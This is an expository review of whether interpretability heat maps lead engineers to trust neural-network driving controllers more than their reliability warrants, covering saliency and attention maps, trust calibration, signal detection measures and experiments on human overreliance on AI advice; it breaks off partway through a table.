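# Do interpretability visualizations increase unwarranted trust in autonomous controllers?

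## Autonomous controllers, heat maps and unwarranted trust

An autonomous controller is a program that turns sensor readings into actions, such as steering a car or moving a robot arm's joints. Many recent controllers are trained neural networks, so engineers did not write the rules that determine their actions and cannot look them up in the code. Interpretability research tries to recover some of those rules. Its most familiar product is the heat map, a colour overlay on a camera image whose warm regions mark the parts of the scene that mattered most to the network's output, by one of several measures. Developers often offer heat maps as a reason to trust a controller. The worry is that heat maps create unwarranted trust, which is more trust than the controller's reliability justifies.

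*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) contains a typical heat map from a driving planner. The planner, DriveSTA, is a neural network that plans a car's path for the next four seconds from camera views, the car's recent motion and a navigation command. In one test scene, a pedestrian crosses the road. DriveSTA's path avoids a collision, while the paths of two rival planners lead to one. DriveSTA's heat map is warm over the road users and the road beside them.

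An engineer who sees this will probably feel reassured, because the car avoided the pedestrian and the map highlights the pedestrian, so the network seems to have detected the person and acted on that. But a network that slowed for the painted crossing or the car ahead could produce the same map, even if the highlighted region had no effect on the path. Rao and colleagues write that the map describes which features the network accessed and does not measure the causal importance of any region. They also report that they chose the comparisons, for their readable patterns, from a pool of 41 of the 12,146 test scenes in which DriveSTA scored at least 95 out of 100 and every rival scored below 80. All of these maps therefore come from successes, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether the map looks different when DriveSTA is about to hit someone.

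*Latent-WAM* (2026), a paper on another driving planner, is less cautious in interpreting attention maps. It presents maps that vary with the driving situation as "confirming" that the network has learned to focus selectively.

### Policies and how they learn

A controller's mapping from observations to actions is called a policy. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes two main ways to train a policy for driving. In imitation learning, engineers train a network to reproduce the recorded actions of human drivers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts, typically in a simulator, and training strengthens behaviour that earned more reward, such as making progress along the route without a collision. Differences between simulators and real roads remain a problem for RL.

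Much current work mixes the two. For each recorded scene, Rao and colleagues generate thousands of variations on the human driver's path, simulate each one against the recorded traffic, and train DriveSTA on those that score well. They tested DriveSTA on recorded drives and in a simulator, not in a car.

Training by imitation or reward does not test which part of the scene the network acted on. Suppose that in the recordings the car ahead nearly always brakes when a pedestrian steps out. A network that learns "brake when the brake lights ahead come on" will reproduce the human drivers almost perfectly and score very well in training, but it won't brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead. People want to see inside a controller because of cases like this, and a heat map seems to show which part of the scene the network used.

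### Saliency maps: blur a patch and see what changes

A saliency map shows how much each part of the input affects the network's output. The simplest method uses gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to read for game-playing policies. They suggested that this is because the pixel changes that move the output fastest often produce images that don't resemble anything in the game. Covering a patch of the image with a grey square has a related problem, since the square adds its own edges and colour, so they blurred the patch instead.

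Their method takes the current frame I and makes a blurred copy A of the whole frame. A mask M, a soft spot centred on one location, then mixes the two:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The new frame I′ equals the original except around the chosen location, where detail fades out. The network processes both frames, and the saliency of the location is

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

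where π stands for the network's raw action scores, the numbers that a final step called softmax converts into probabilities. In words, S is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction and painted the results over the frame.

A made-up example shows what S leaves out. A driving policy gives raw scores to three actions, in the order brake, hold speed, accelerate.

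| Blurred region | Raw scores | S | Chance of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | – | 67% |
| Pedestrian | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 31% |
| Pedestrian, in a policy with the opposite habit | 3, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 | 90% |
| Shop sign | 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 67% |

The second row is what the engineer hopes for: hide the pedestrian and the policy mostly stops braking. In the third row hiding the pedestrian makes braking *more* likely, so this policy treats a visible pedestrian as a reason to drive on. The pedestrian is exactly as bright on both maps, because squaring throws away the direction of the change. The shop sign is twice as bright as the pedestrian although blurring it changes no probability at all. Adding the same amount to every raw score has no effect on the softmax probabilities, but S counts it. (Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because those gave sharper maps than the probabilities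 did.)

The method also blurs only one patch at a time, in one frame, so a dim region does not prove that the policy ignores what is there. If two pedestrians stand in the road and either would be enough to make the policy brake, blurring one leaves the other visible, and both can appear dim. Because the earlier frames stay sharp, a policy with memory may already have stored what the blur removes.

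A bright region means only that the scores changed when that patch lost detail. Motzkus and Bernhard criticize saliency methods for showing which input a model focuses on but not what the model has learned to represent. For example, a heat map highlights the same pixels whether the model has learned to represent "person" or "tall dark shape".

### Attention maps: read off the weights

Attention maps need no blurring, because the numbers already exist inside the network. Many modern networks cut the image into patches and represent each patch j by a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j. A part of the network that needs information, say the part that computes one point of the planned path, issues a query vector q. The layer compares the query with every key and converts the comparisons into weights:

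a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q·k_l / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all patches. The layer then passes on the weighted mixture Σ a_j v_j. An attention map colours each patch by its weight a_j.

The weight is patch j's share in one mixing step. It doesn't reflect the size of the patch's value vector or what later layers do with the mixture. A patch with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is near zero. Earlier layers have usually blended information between patches, so the vector at the pedestrian's position may carry information about the traffic light. The weights also always add up to one, so some patches receive weight even when nothing in the image bears on the decision.

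A published map is several steps further from the network than the formula is. For the component that refines candidate paths, Rao and colleagues averaged the weights over 12 refinement steps, 12 layers, 8 parallel attention units per layer and 8 points on the path, so each picture combines 9,216 separate sets of weights. That average could hide a single unit that drives the braking decision. They then scaled each map's colours to its own range of values. Perfectly even attention would give each of the map's 128 cells about 0.78%, but if the real weights ran only from 0.7% to 0.9%, the picture would still go from the coldest colour to the warmest. The map also covers only the video features, although the refiner can attend to the car's motion history and separate features from four camera views. DriveSTA might have detected the pedestrian through one of these omitted inputs.

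The issue here is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation shows what determined the output. A direct way to check it is an intervention test: change something in the scene, the input or the network and see whether the action changes as the explanation predicts. Blurring builds a small intervention test into the map, whereas attention weights involve no intervention. Rao and colleagues ran an intervention test elsewhere in their paper. They blanked the video features in the component that ranks candidate paths, and the quality of the chosen path differed by 4.41 points out of 100 on first-draft candidates and 3.20 on refined ones. The video therefore matters to the ranking, but the test doesn't show which part of the image matters.

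A test like the one in *Pictura* (2026), which doesn't use a heat map, comes closer to answering the engineer's question about the pedestrian. The test moves a pedestrian along a fixed path, part of which is hidden behind a parked vehicle, and records how a camera-based policy's tendency to brake changes. The braking response rises as the pedestrian comes into view and falls back towards zero when the vehicle hides the pedestrian again. This is evidence that a visible pedestrian causes this policy to brake.

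### Trust, reliance and calibration

The engineer's reassurance is a state of mind, distinct from what the engineer does next. The standard source for this distinction is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but be too busy to do without it.

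Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is that some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits.

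They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. This property matters a great deal for heat maps. A picture that makes people equally more comfortable with every controller, or with every decision of one controller, raises trust without changing its resolution. That could even improve calibration if people started out too suspicious, but it would not help anyone recognize when the controller goes wrong.

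People's questionnaire answers about trust can also differ from their behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes perceived trust, which people report, from demonstrated trust, which shows in what they do. For decisions made with AI advice, it defines over-reliance as accepting wrong output and under-reliance as rejecting correct output. For example, a person who rates their trust in a controller at six out of seven may still monitor it closely, while someone who rates it at three may approve everything it does at the end of a long shift.

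*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, reports that many studies assume explanations raise trust and treat raising it as the goal. The survey points out that explanations can show that a correct output should be accepted or that a wrong one should be rejected, and that the second use gets less attention. People also seem to judge a system partly by how sensible its explanations look. In an experiment on image classification, described in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that this affected how accurate users thought the system was, independently of the accuracy they had observed.

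### A hundred clips

An invented example shows how a heat map can seem to help while making a safety check worse. Viewers watch 100 short clips of a driving policy and flag the ones in which they think it is making a mistake. The policy fails in 20 of the clips. One group sees plain video, and the other sees the same video with heat maps.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
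| Sound clips flagged (of 80) | 16 | 8 |
| Clips judged correctly (of 100) | 76 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Failures among accepted clips | 8 of 72 (11%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Criterion c | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Viewers with heat maps miss 12 failures, compared with 8 for viewers without them, even though their overall accuracy is higher (80% versus 76%). A paper could report the higher accuracy as evidence that heat maps help people judge the policy, but a viewer who flagged nothing would also score 80%.

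Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence, separates two things that accuracy lumps together. It assumes that each clip leaves the viewer with an impression of how suspicious the driving was. Failures leave a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds of clip overlap, and the viewer flags whatever exceeds some personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from failures and the average from sound clips, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages; a higher c means that the viewer needs more suspicion before flagging. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

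d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Since z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84, d′ without maps is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and ways to compute them. The simple versions used here assume that the impressions from both kinds of clip follow normal curves of equal width.

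In the example, d′ hardly changes. The viewers with maps are no better at telling failures from sound driving, and possibly slightly worse. But the threshold shifts from 0.29 to 0.77, toward accepting what the policy does. These viewers are more comfortable with all of the policy's driving, including its failures.

Whether that shift is a mistake depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the viewers without maps were flagging too much, and some extra acceptance is an improvement, which is why accuracy went up. But the maps add 4 missed failures and remove 8 false alarms, so they do more harm than good if a missed failure is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. For a car near a pedestrian, it is surely far more than twice as bad, since a false alarm only takes an engineer a few minutes to review a clip that turns out to be fine.

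The same separation appears in work on AI advice and oversight. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to how human overseers catch inaccurate and unfair outputs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division using decision theory. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker and divides their shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. It measures both in lost payoff rather than number of errors, because some errors have almost no effect on the payoff. By that standard, a study of controllers should weight a missed pedestrian more heavily than an unnecessary flag.

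### What a study has to measure

The experiment needs a group that judges the same clips without a heat map. Without this group, nobody could tell that the 40% of failures caught in the example is worse than what people catch unaided. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, notes that a condition without explanations is especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any influence.

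Experimenters also need enough clips in which the controller is wrong, and they have to know which clips those are. This is difficult because good controllers rarely fail. A hundred clips of a policy that fails 2% of the time contain about two failures, too few to measure error detection, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Even 20 failures would be too few if each group contributed only one judgment of each, because the drop from 60% to 40% would then have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and chance alone could easily produce it. With ten viewers per group, and so 200 judgments, the standard error falls to about 5 points, or somewhat more in practice because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

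Results should give hits and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure or rate of agreement with the AI hides the trade-off between them. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies of people making decisions with AI help and kept 22 of 729 results, excluding, among others, studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. Readers also need to check how each study defines a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection to AI recommendations, defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Under that convention, the 100 clips would give the same d′, but c would change sign. Hit rates of 0 or 1, from viewers who catch no failures or all of them, need adjusting because z is infinite at those values. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of how people spot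 dangerous scenes, uses the common correction of replacing these rates with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

Trust questionnaires are a useful addition to these measures, but not a substitute for them. If stated trust rises while hits fall, the study has found unwarranted trust.

The best studies would include a placebo group that sees a meaningless explanation. The idea goes back to an experiment, described by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people queuing at a library photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher gave the meaningless reason of having "to make copies". In their own small study of a diet app, with 30 participants,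 Eiband and colleagues saw signs of the same effect on stated trust. They concluded that researchers can attribute an effect to an explanation's content, rather than its mere presence, only if they include a placebo group. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), very few studies of AI explanations include a placebo.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) included a placebo for written explanations, to separate the effect of a text's content from the effect of having extra text at all. Their judges were language models standing in for people, so only the design carries over. An easy placebo for a heat map is the heat map from a different clip, though viewers might notice it highlighting empty sky. A more demanding placebo would run an ordinary object detector over the video and colour every car and pedestrian, without consulting the controller. This overlay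 would look as sensible as the real map, perhaps more so. If viewers accept as many of the policy's mistakes with it as with the real map, and catch no fewer, then the real map's effect on them did not come from information about the controller.

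## Experiments on whether explanations help people reject wrong AI advice

Most controlled experiments on explanations use tasks much simpler than driving. A person sees an AI's recommended answer, with or without an explanation, and then decides. Researchers can include as many wrong recommendations as they like, whereas a good driving policy rarely fails in tests. These experiments can't establish how explanations affect someone watching a self-driving car, but they do test whether an explanation helps a person catch a mistake at all.

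In early experiments, people who saw an AI's advice along with its reasons made better decisions than people on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight of these results and found that in every case the AI alone would have done better than the person with its help. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they follow its advice without thinking.

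### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and the average participant were about equally accurate. Each of their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

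One group worked alone, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, which is close to a saliency map for text. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments as the explanations.

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than people alone (82%) or the AI alone (84%). People who also saw highlighted words scored 88%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

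That flat total combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to human readers, who then learned to rely on the AI less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two incorrect answers.

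Better explanations did not fix the problem. In one version, a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand, and the display added the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. When participants described how they had used the AI, only 17 (5%) mentioned using the explanation to check its reasoning, while 29 mentioned using it to read faster.

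### Showing people the whole model

One objection to studies of word highlights is that the highlights only approximate what the AI did. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using a model simple enough to display in full, a linear regression that priced New York flats by multiplying each feature by a fixed dollar amount and adding up the results. Displaying those amounts showed exactly how the model worked, which none of the heat maps in the previous section did. Some participants saw the amounts and others saw only the final price. Every group saw the same flats and the same prices, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

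The model had a flaw that anyone could see in its numbers. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had. The researchers invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom flat of 726 square feet. The second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, as much as another 700 square feet would have.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who could see the model corrected this inflated price less than participants who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. People who could see a model with only two features were better than the other groups at predicting its prices, but knowing how it worked did not lead them to notice where it failed. In the first experiment, participants also reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model than in a hidden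 eight-feature one, but they did not follow its prices more closely.

Two further experiments were designed to find the reason. In the third, 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before they heard about any model, and the difference between those who could see the model's workings and those who couldn't disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the model no longer made a significant difference, whereas it was harmful again for participants who didn't get the message.

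Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the display overloaded people with numbers, so they paid less attention to the flat. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants in the first two experiments had just guessed what price the model would predict, and those who understood the model guessed high. But the gap remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the model's prediction, so anchoring cannot fully explain it.

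The evidence on errors is limited because each experiment included only two unusual flats. In the first two experiments, the other unusual flat was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, and seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price for it. The harm may occur only when the model makes a glaring mistake, which is worrying because those are the mistakes we would most expect people to catch.

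### Making people think before they see the advice

If people overlook errors because they don't look closely, an interface could force them to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was lower but similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice and was right about which ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

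In the simple designs, participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. One version also warned them when the AI was unsure. The other designs used cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Some participants had to click a button to see the advice, some had to answer first and could then revise, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

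| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Judging by the first row, the AI helped and the design made no difference. In the second row, which covers meals the AI got wrong, people without any help found the right ingredient about half the time, while people given advice and an explanation almost never did. Forcing people to think recovered less than half of that loss.

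The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so the drop can't be attributed to the explanations. But the explanations didn't prevent it, even though they contained enough information to reveal the AI's planted errors. They included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized, and in every planted error the AI had missed the most important ingredient. A participant who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that, for example, rice was missing from the list.

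Participants who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong ingredient choices, but no more likely to follow its correct ones. People also tended to prefer and trust the designs under which they caught fewer errors, so a developer who picked an explanation interface by asking users which one they liked would probably pick a bad one.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forced thinking helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than it helped other participants. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy mental effort got the whole task right (both the ingredient and its best replacement) 11% of the time with forced thinking, up from 2%. For the others, the rise was from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

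### Written reasons and highlighted words

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared two kinds of explanation and included the group that the meal experiment lacked. Their 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The language model GPT-4 labeled each piece of praise and explained its label by highlighting words, giving written reasons, or both. Each participant judged 20 items in each condition, four of which GPT-4 had labeled incorrectly.

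The table averages the results for tutors and non-tutors, weighted by the size of each group.

| | People wrong when the AI was wrong | People wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% |
| Label only | 71% | 17% |
| Label and highlighting | 72% | 15% |
| Label and written reasons | 77% | 14% |
| All three | 78% | 12% |

In the top row, people working without any AI made the wrong call on 53% of the items that the AI got wrong, because those items were hard. Counting every agreement with a wrong label as over-reliance would therefore attribute to the AI many errors that people would have made anyway. Seeing the wrong label raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points, and adding written reasons raised it by another 6 or 7.

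Written reasons led people to accept more of the AI's wrong labels and reject fewer of its right ones, and both effects were statistically significant. People did not get better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Their sensitivity, calculated from the averages in the table, was 0.41 with the label alone and 0.35 with written reasons. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, although explanations added several seconds to judgments that otherwise took six or seven.

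Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. This is only mildly reassuring about heat maps, which are also a form of highlighting. Each person saw only four wrong labels in each condition, so the study could easily have missed a small harm, and the non-tutors accepted slightly more wrong labels with highlighting (79%) than without it (76%).

### The "false trust" rate

Participants in these experiments could often have worked out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted people who could not, so they gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

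One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering) or a summary of it. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards, arguing either for the answer or both for and against it. The false trust rate is the share of wrong answers among those a person accepted as correct.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
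|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

False trust, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, was lowest among those who saw the explanation that gave both sides. It was highest among those who saw the answer alone, yet Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with the answer alone. They attribute the high rate in the answer-only group to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups' knowledge should have been just as limited.

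The false trust rate is easy to misread because it depends on how often people accept right answers as well as wrong ones. Half of the answers were wrong, so the rate is the second column divided by the sum of the first two. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58% against 54%), but their false trust rate was lower because they also accepted many more right answers. For a system whose mistakes can injure someone, the proportion of wrong outputs that people accept is the number to look at first.

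Any of the differences in that column could be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 7-point gap between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone has a standard error of about 7 points. Presenting arguments on both sides is promising but needs a bigger test. When Bansal and colleagues tested a similar approach, with highlights for both answers, people agreed with the AI less when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

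Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people advice alone, or advice with highlighted features, similar examples or both. No style of explanation improved any form of reliance over advice alone. The styles with examples were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and those they single out for testing feature highlights or examples found no effect on appropriate reliance. Forced thinking and second opinions did better. This tally doesn't account for effect sizes, and 20 of the 22 studies used participants with no special expertise, so it is weak evidence about engineers.

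### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from experiments with mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier experiments mostly tested explanations that took about as much work to check as the task took to do. For example, reading an AI's written argument about a passage takes roughly as long as reading the passage. People can reasonably decide that such an explanation isn't worth the effort, and one that is easier to check could change that decision.

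A simplified version of the account fits in two inequalities. Suppose that a person who does the task, or who checks the AI's answer, always ends up with the right answer. Let B be the value of a right answer to that person, p the probability that the AI is right, t the cost in effort of doing the task, and c the cost of checking with the help of the explanation. Accepting the advice blindly is worth pB on average, doing the task is worth B − t, and checking is worth B − c. Checking is then the best option only if

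c < t and c < (1 − p)B

If a right answer is worth $1 and an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its advice is worthwhile only if the effort costs the person less than 20 cents. If an explanation cuts that cost from 60 cents to 30, the person still does better by accepting the advice unchecked. Cutting it to 10 cents would lead someone who accepted everything to start checking. But if doing the task unaided costs only 5 cents of effort, the person will do that instead and the explanation is irrelevant.

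Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Mazes suit this test because finding a way out can take a long search, while tracing a proposed route is quick. On easy mazes, explanations did not change over-reliance, as in earlier work. On harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. In two studies that varied how hard the explanations were to use, easier explanations reduced over-reliance more.

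In the fourth study, people also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. The last study measured the monetary value people placed on explanations, which was higher when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow. These results are evidence against the idea that explanations inevitably make people agree uncritically.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) makes a related but more pessimistic argument: explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the AI's answer, and most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation looks like. A maze is an exception because a person can follow the suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. Highlighted words do not prove that a beer review is positive, and a patch of colour over a pedestrian proves even less about whether the planned path is safe. To check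 the path, a viewer has to look at the road, which they can do without the coloured patch.

Fok also distinguishes between judging reliance by outcome and by strategy. Someone who follows a very reliable AI on the one occasion when it is wrong has relied badly by outcome, though following it may have been a good strategy. The inequalities imply that when an AI is 99% reliable, a person who gains $1 from a right answer should spend no more than one cent's worth of effort on checking. As a controller improves, an individual viewer has less reason to check any given decision, unless the viewer would personally lose a lot from a failure.

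A study of harder questions offers some evidence that the effort of checking an answer matters. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, picked questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. It rose by 17 points where the model's answer was right, but by only 5 where it was wrong, which could be chance. The display helped most when it saved people work, for example by giving them one specific claim to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to take a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations.

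Casolin and colleagues object that this line of research, including the maze experiments, looked only at over-reliance and did not compare people's decisions with the ones they would have made unaided. An explanation that made people suspicious of all AI advice would also reduce over-reliance. They point to an earlier experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that took people's first answers into account. In that experiment, highlighted features helped people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but did not significantly help them keep a right answer when the AI was wrong.

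The meal experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the verification theory, because people could have found the missing ingredient but mostly did not. Evidently, being able to verify an answer isn't enough. The cost account can explain this result, since comparing the list with the photograph was about as much work as doing that part of the task, and the only bonus was $3 for the best performer in each batch of participants.

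In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw the more radical conclusion that qualified experts should certify a system's performance by testing its outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, rather than rely on after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust. They would keep interpretability as a technical tool for people who study the model itself.

### Why people accept wrong advice

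Buçinca and colleagues doubt that people weigh each explanation on its merits. They think people form a general opinion of how competent the AI is, and that the mere presence of an explanation can raise it. This fits the diet-app experiment by Eiband and colleagues, in which even empty explanations showed signs of raising stated trust. The exam problems offer another hint. When participants called a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, though only 56% of their judgments were right. (They may have called it helpful *because* it had already convinced them.)

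The tutoring results fit this theory less well. If the presence of an explanation were all that mattered, highlighted words should have made people accept more wrong labels, as written reasons did. Perhaps a fluent paragraph seems more competent than a few coloured words. If so, a heat map's effect on trust may depend on how expert it looks, which has little to do with how faithful it is.

Another theory is that people avoid mental effort. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and most people use the slow kind sparingly. If so, an explanation's content matters little until something interrupts their fast thinking. Both the forced-thinking designs and the red warning about bathrooms support this theory, since they helped people correct the AI without improving the explanation.

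In another theory, people also save effort, but they choose whether to check the AI's advice based on their incentives and how much effort checking takes. Its advantage is that it predicts when explanations will help, and the results of the maze studies match those predictions. Its weakness is that researchers can explain almost any result afterward by saying that checking must have taken too much effort. The theory therefore needs independent measurements of that effort, as in the last maze study.

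A placebo explanation could distinguish these theories. If people take explanations as a sign of competence, those who see an empty one should accept more wrong answers than those who see the advice alone. If only the effort of checking matters, both groups should accept wrong answers equally often, since an empty explanation doesn't make the advice easier to check. Eiband and colleagues' result doesn't settle this because it concerns self-reported trust.

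People revise their opinion of an AI when they see it fail. Participants in the review experiments learned after every answer whether they had been right, and this apparently made them wary on the book reviews. A good controller rarely fails, and people watching it can learn from a failure only if they notice it.

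## Experiments with heat maps on image classifiers

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "beagle" or "pneumonia", to a picture. Heat maps on photographs look much like the ones developers publish for driving controllers, so these experiments are more relevant here than experiments with highlighted words. Researchers can also pick pictures that the classifier mislabels, or train a classifier to have a particular flaw.

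A person can be good at judging whether a classifier has labeled a picture correctly and still miss an unknown flaw in how it chooses labels, because a flawed classifier is often right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a tag one hospital puts on its images. Nearly every label the engineer checks will be correct as long as the tag goes along with the disease, but the network will start making errors when X-rays come from elsewhere.

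A third task in some experiments is to predict what the classifier will do with a new picture. Heat maps could plausibly help with any one of these tasks but not the others.

### Judging one prediction

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed people a picture with a heat map for the classifier's prediction and asked whether the prediction was correct. They hid the predicted label so that participants had to judge from the map instead of their own knowledge. Each version of the study had 50 participants and used either pictures of bird species or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

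Two of the methods they tested produce heat maps. Grad-CAM takes the features that a late layer of the network detects and weights them by how strongly they affect the label's score. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its map shows the actual calculation. The last column of the table gives d′, the sensitivity measure from the hundred-clip example, calculated here from the average acceptance rates.

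| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72% | 67% | 0.15 |
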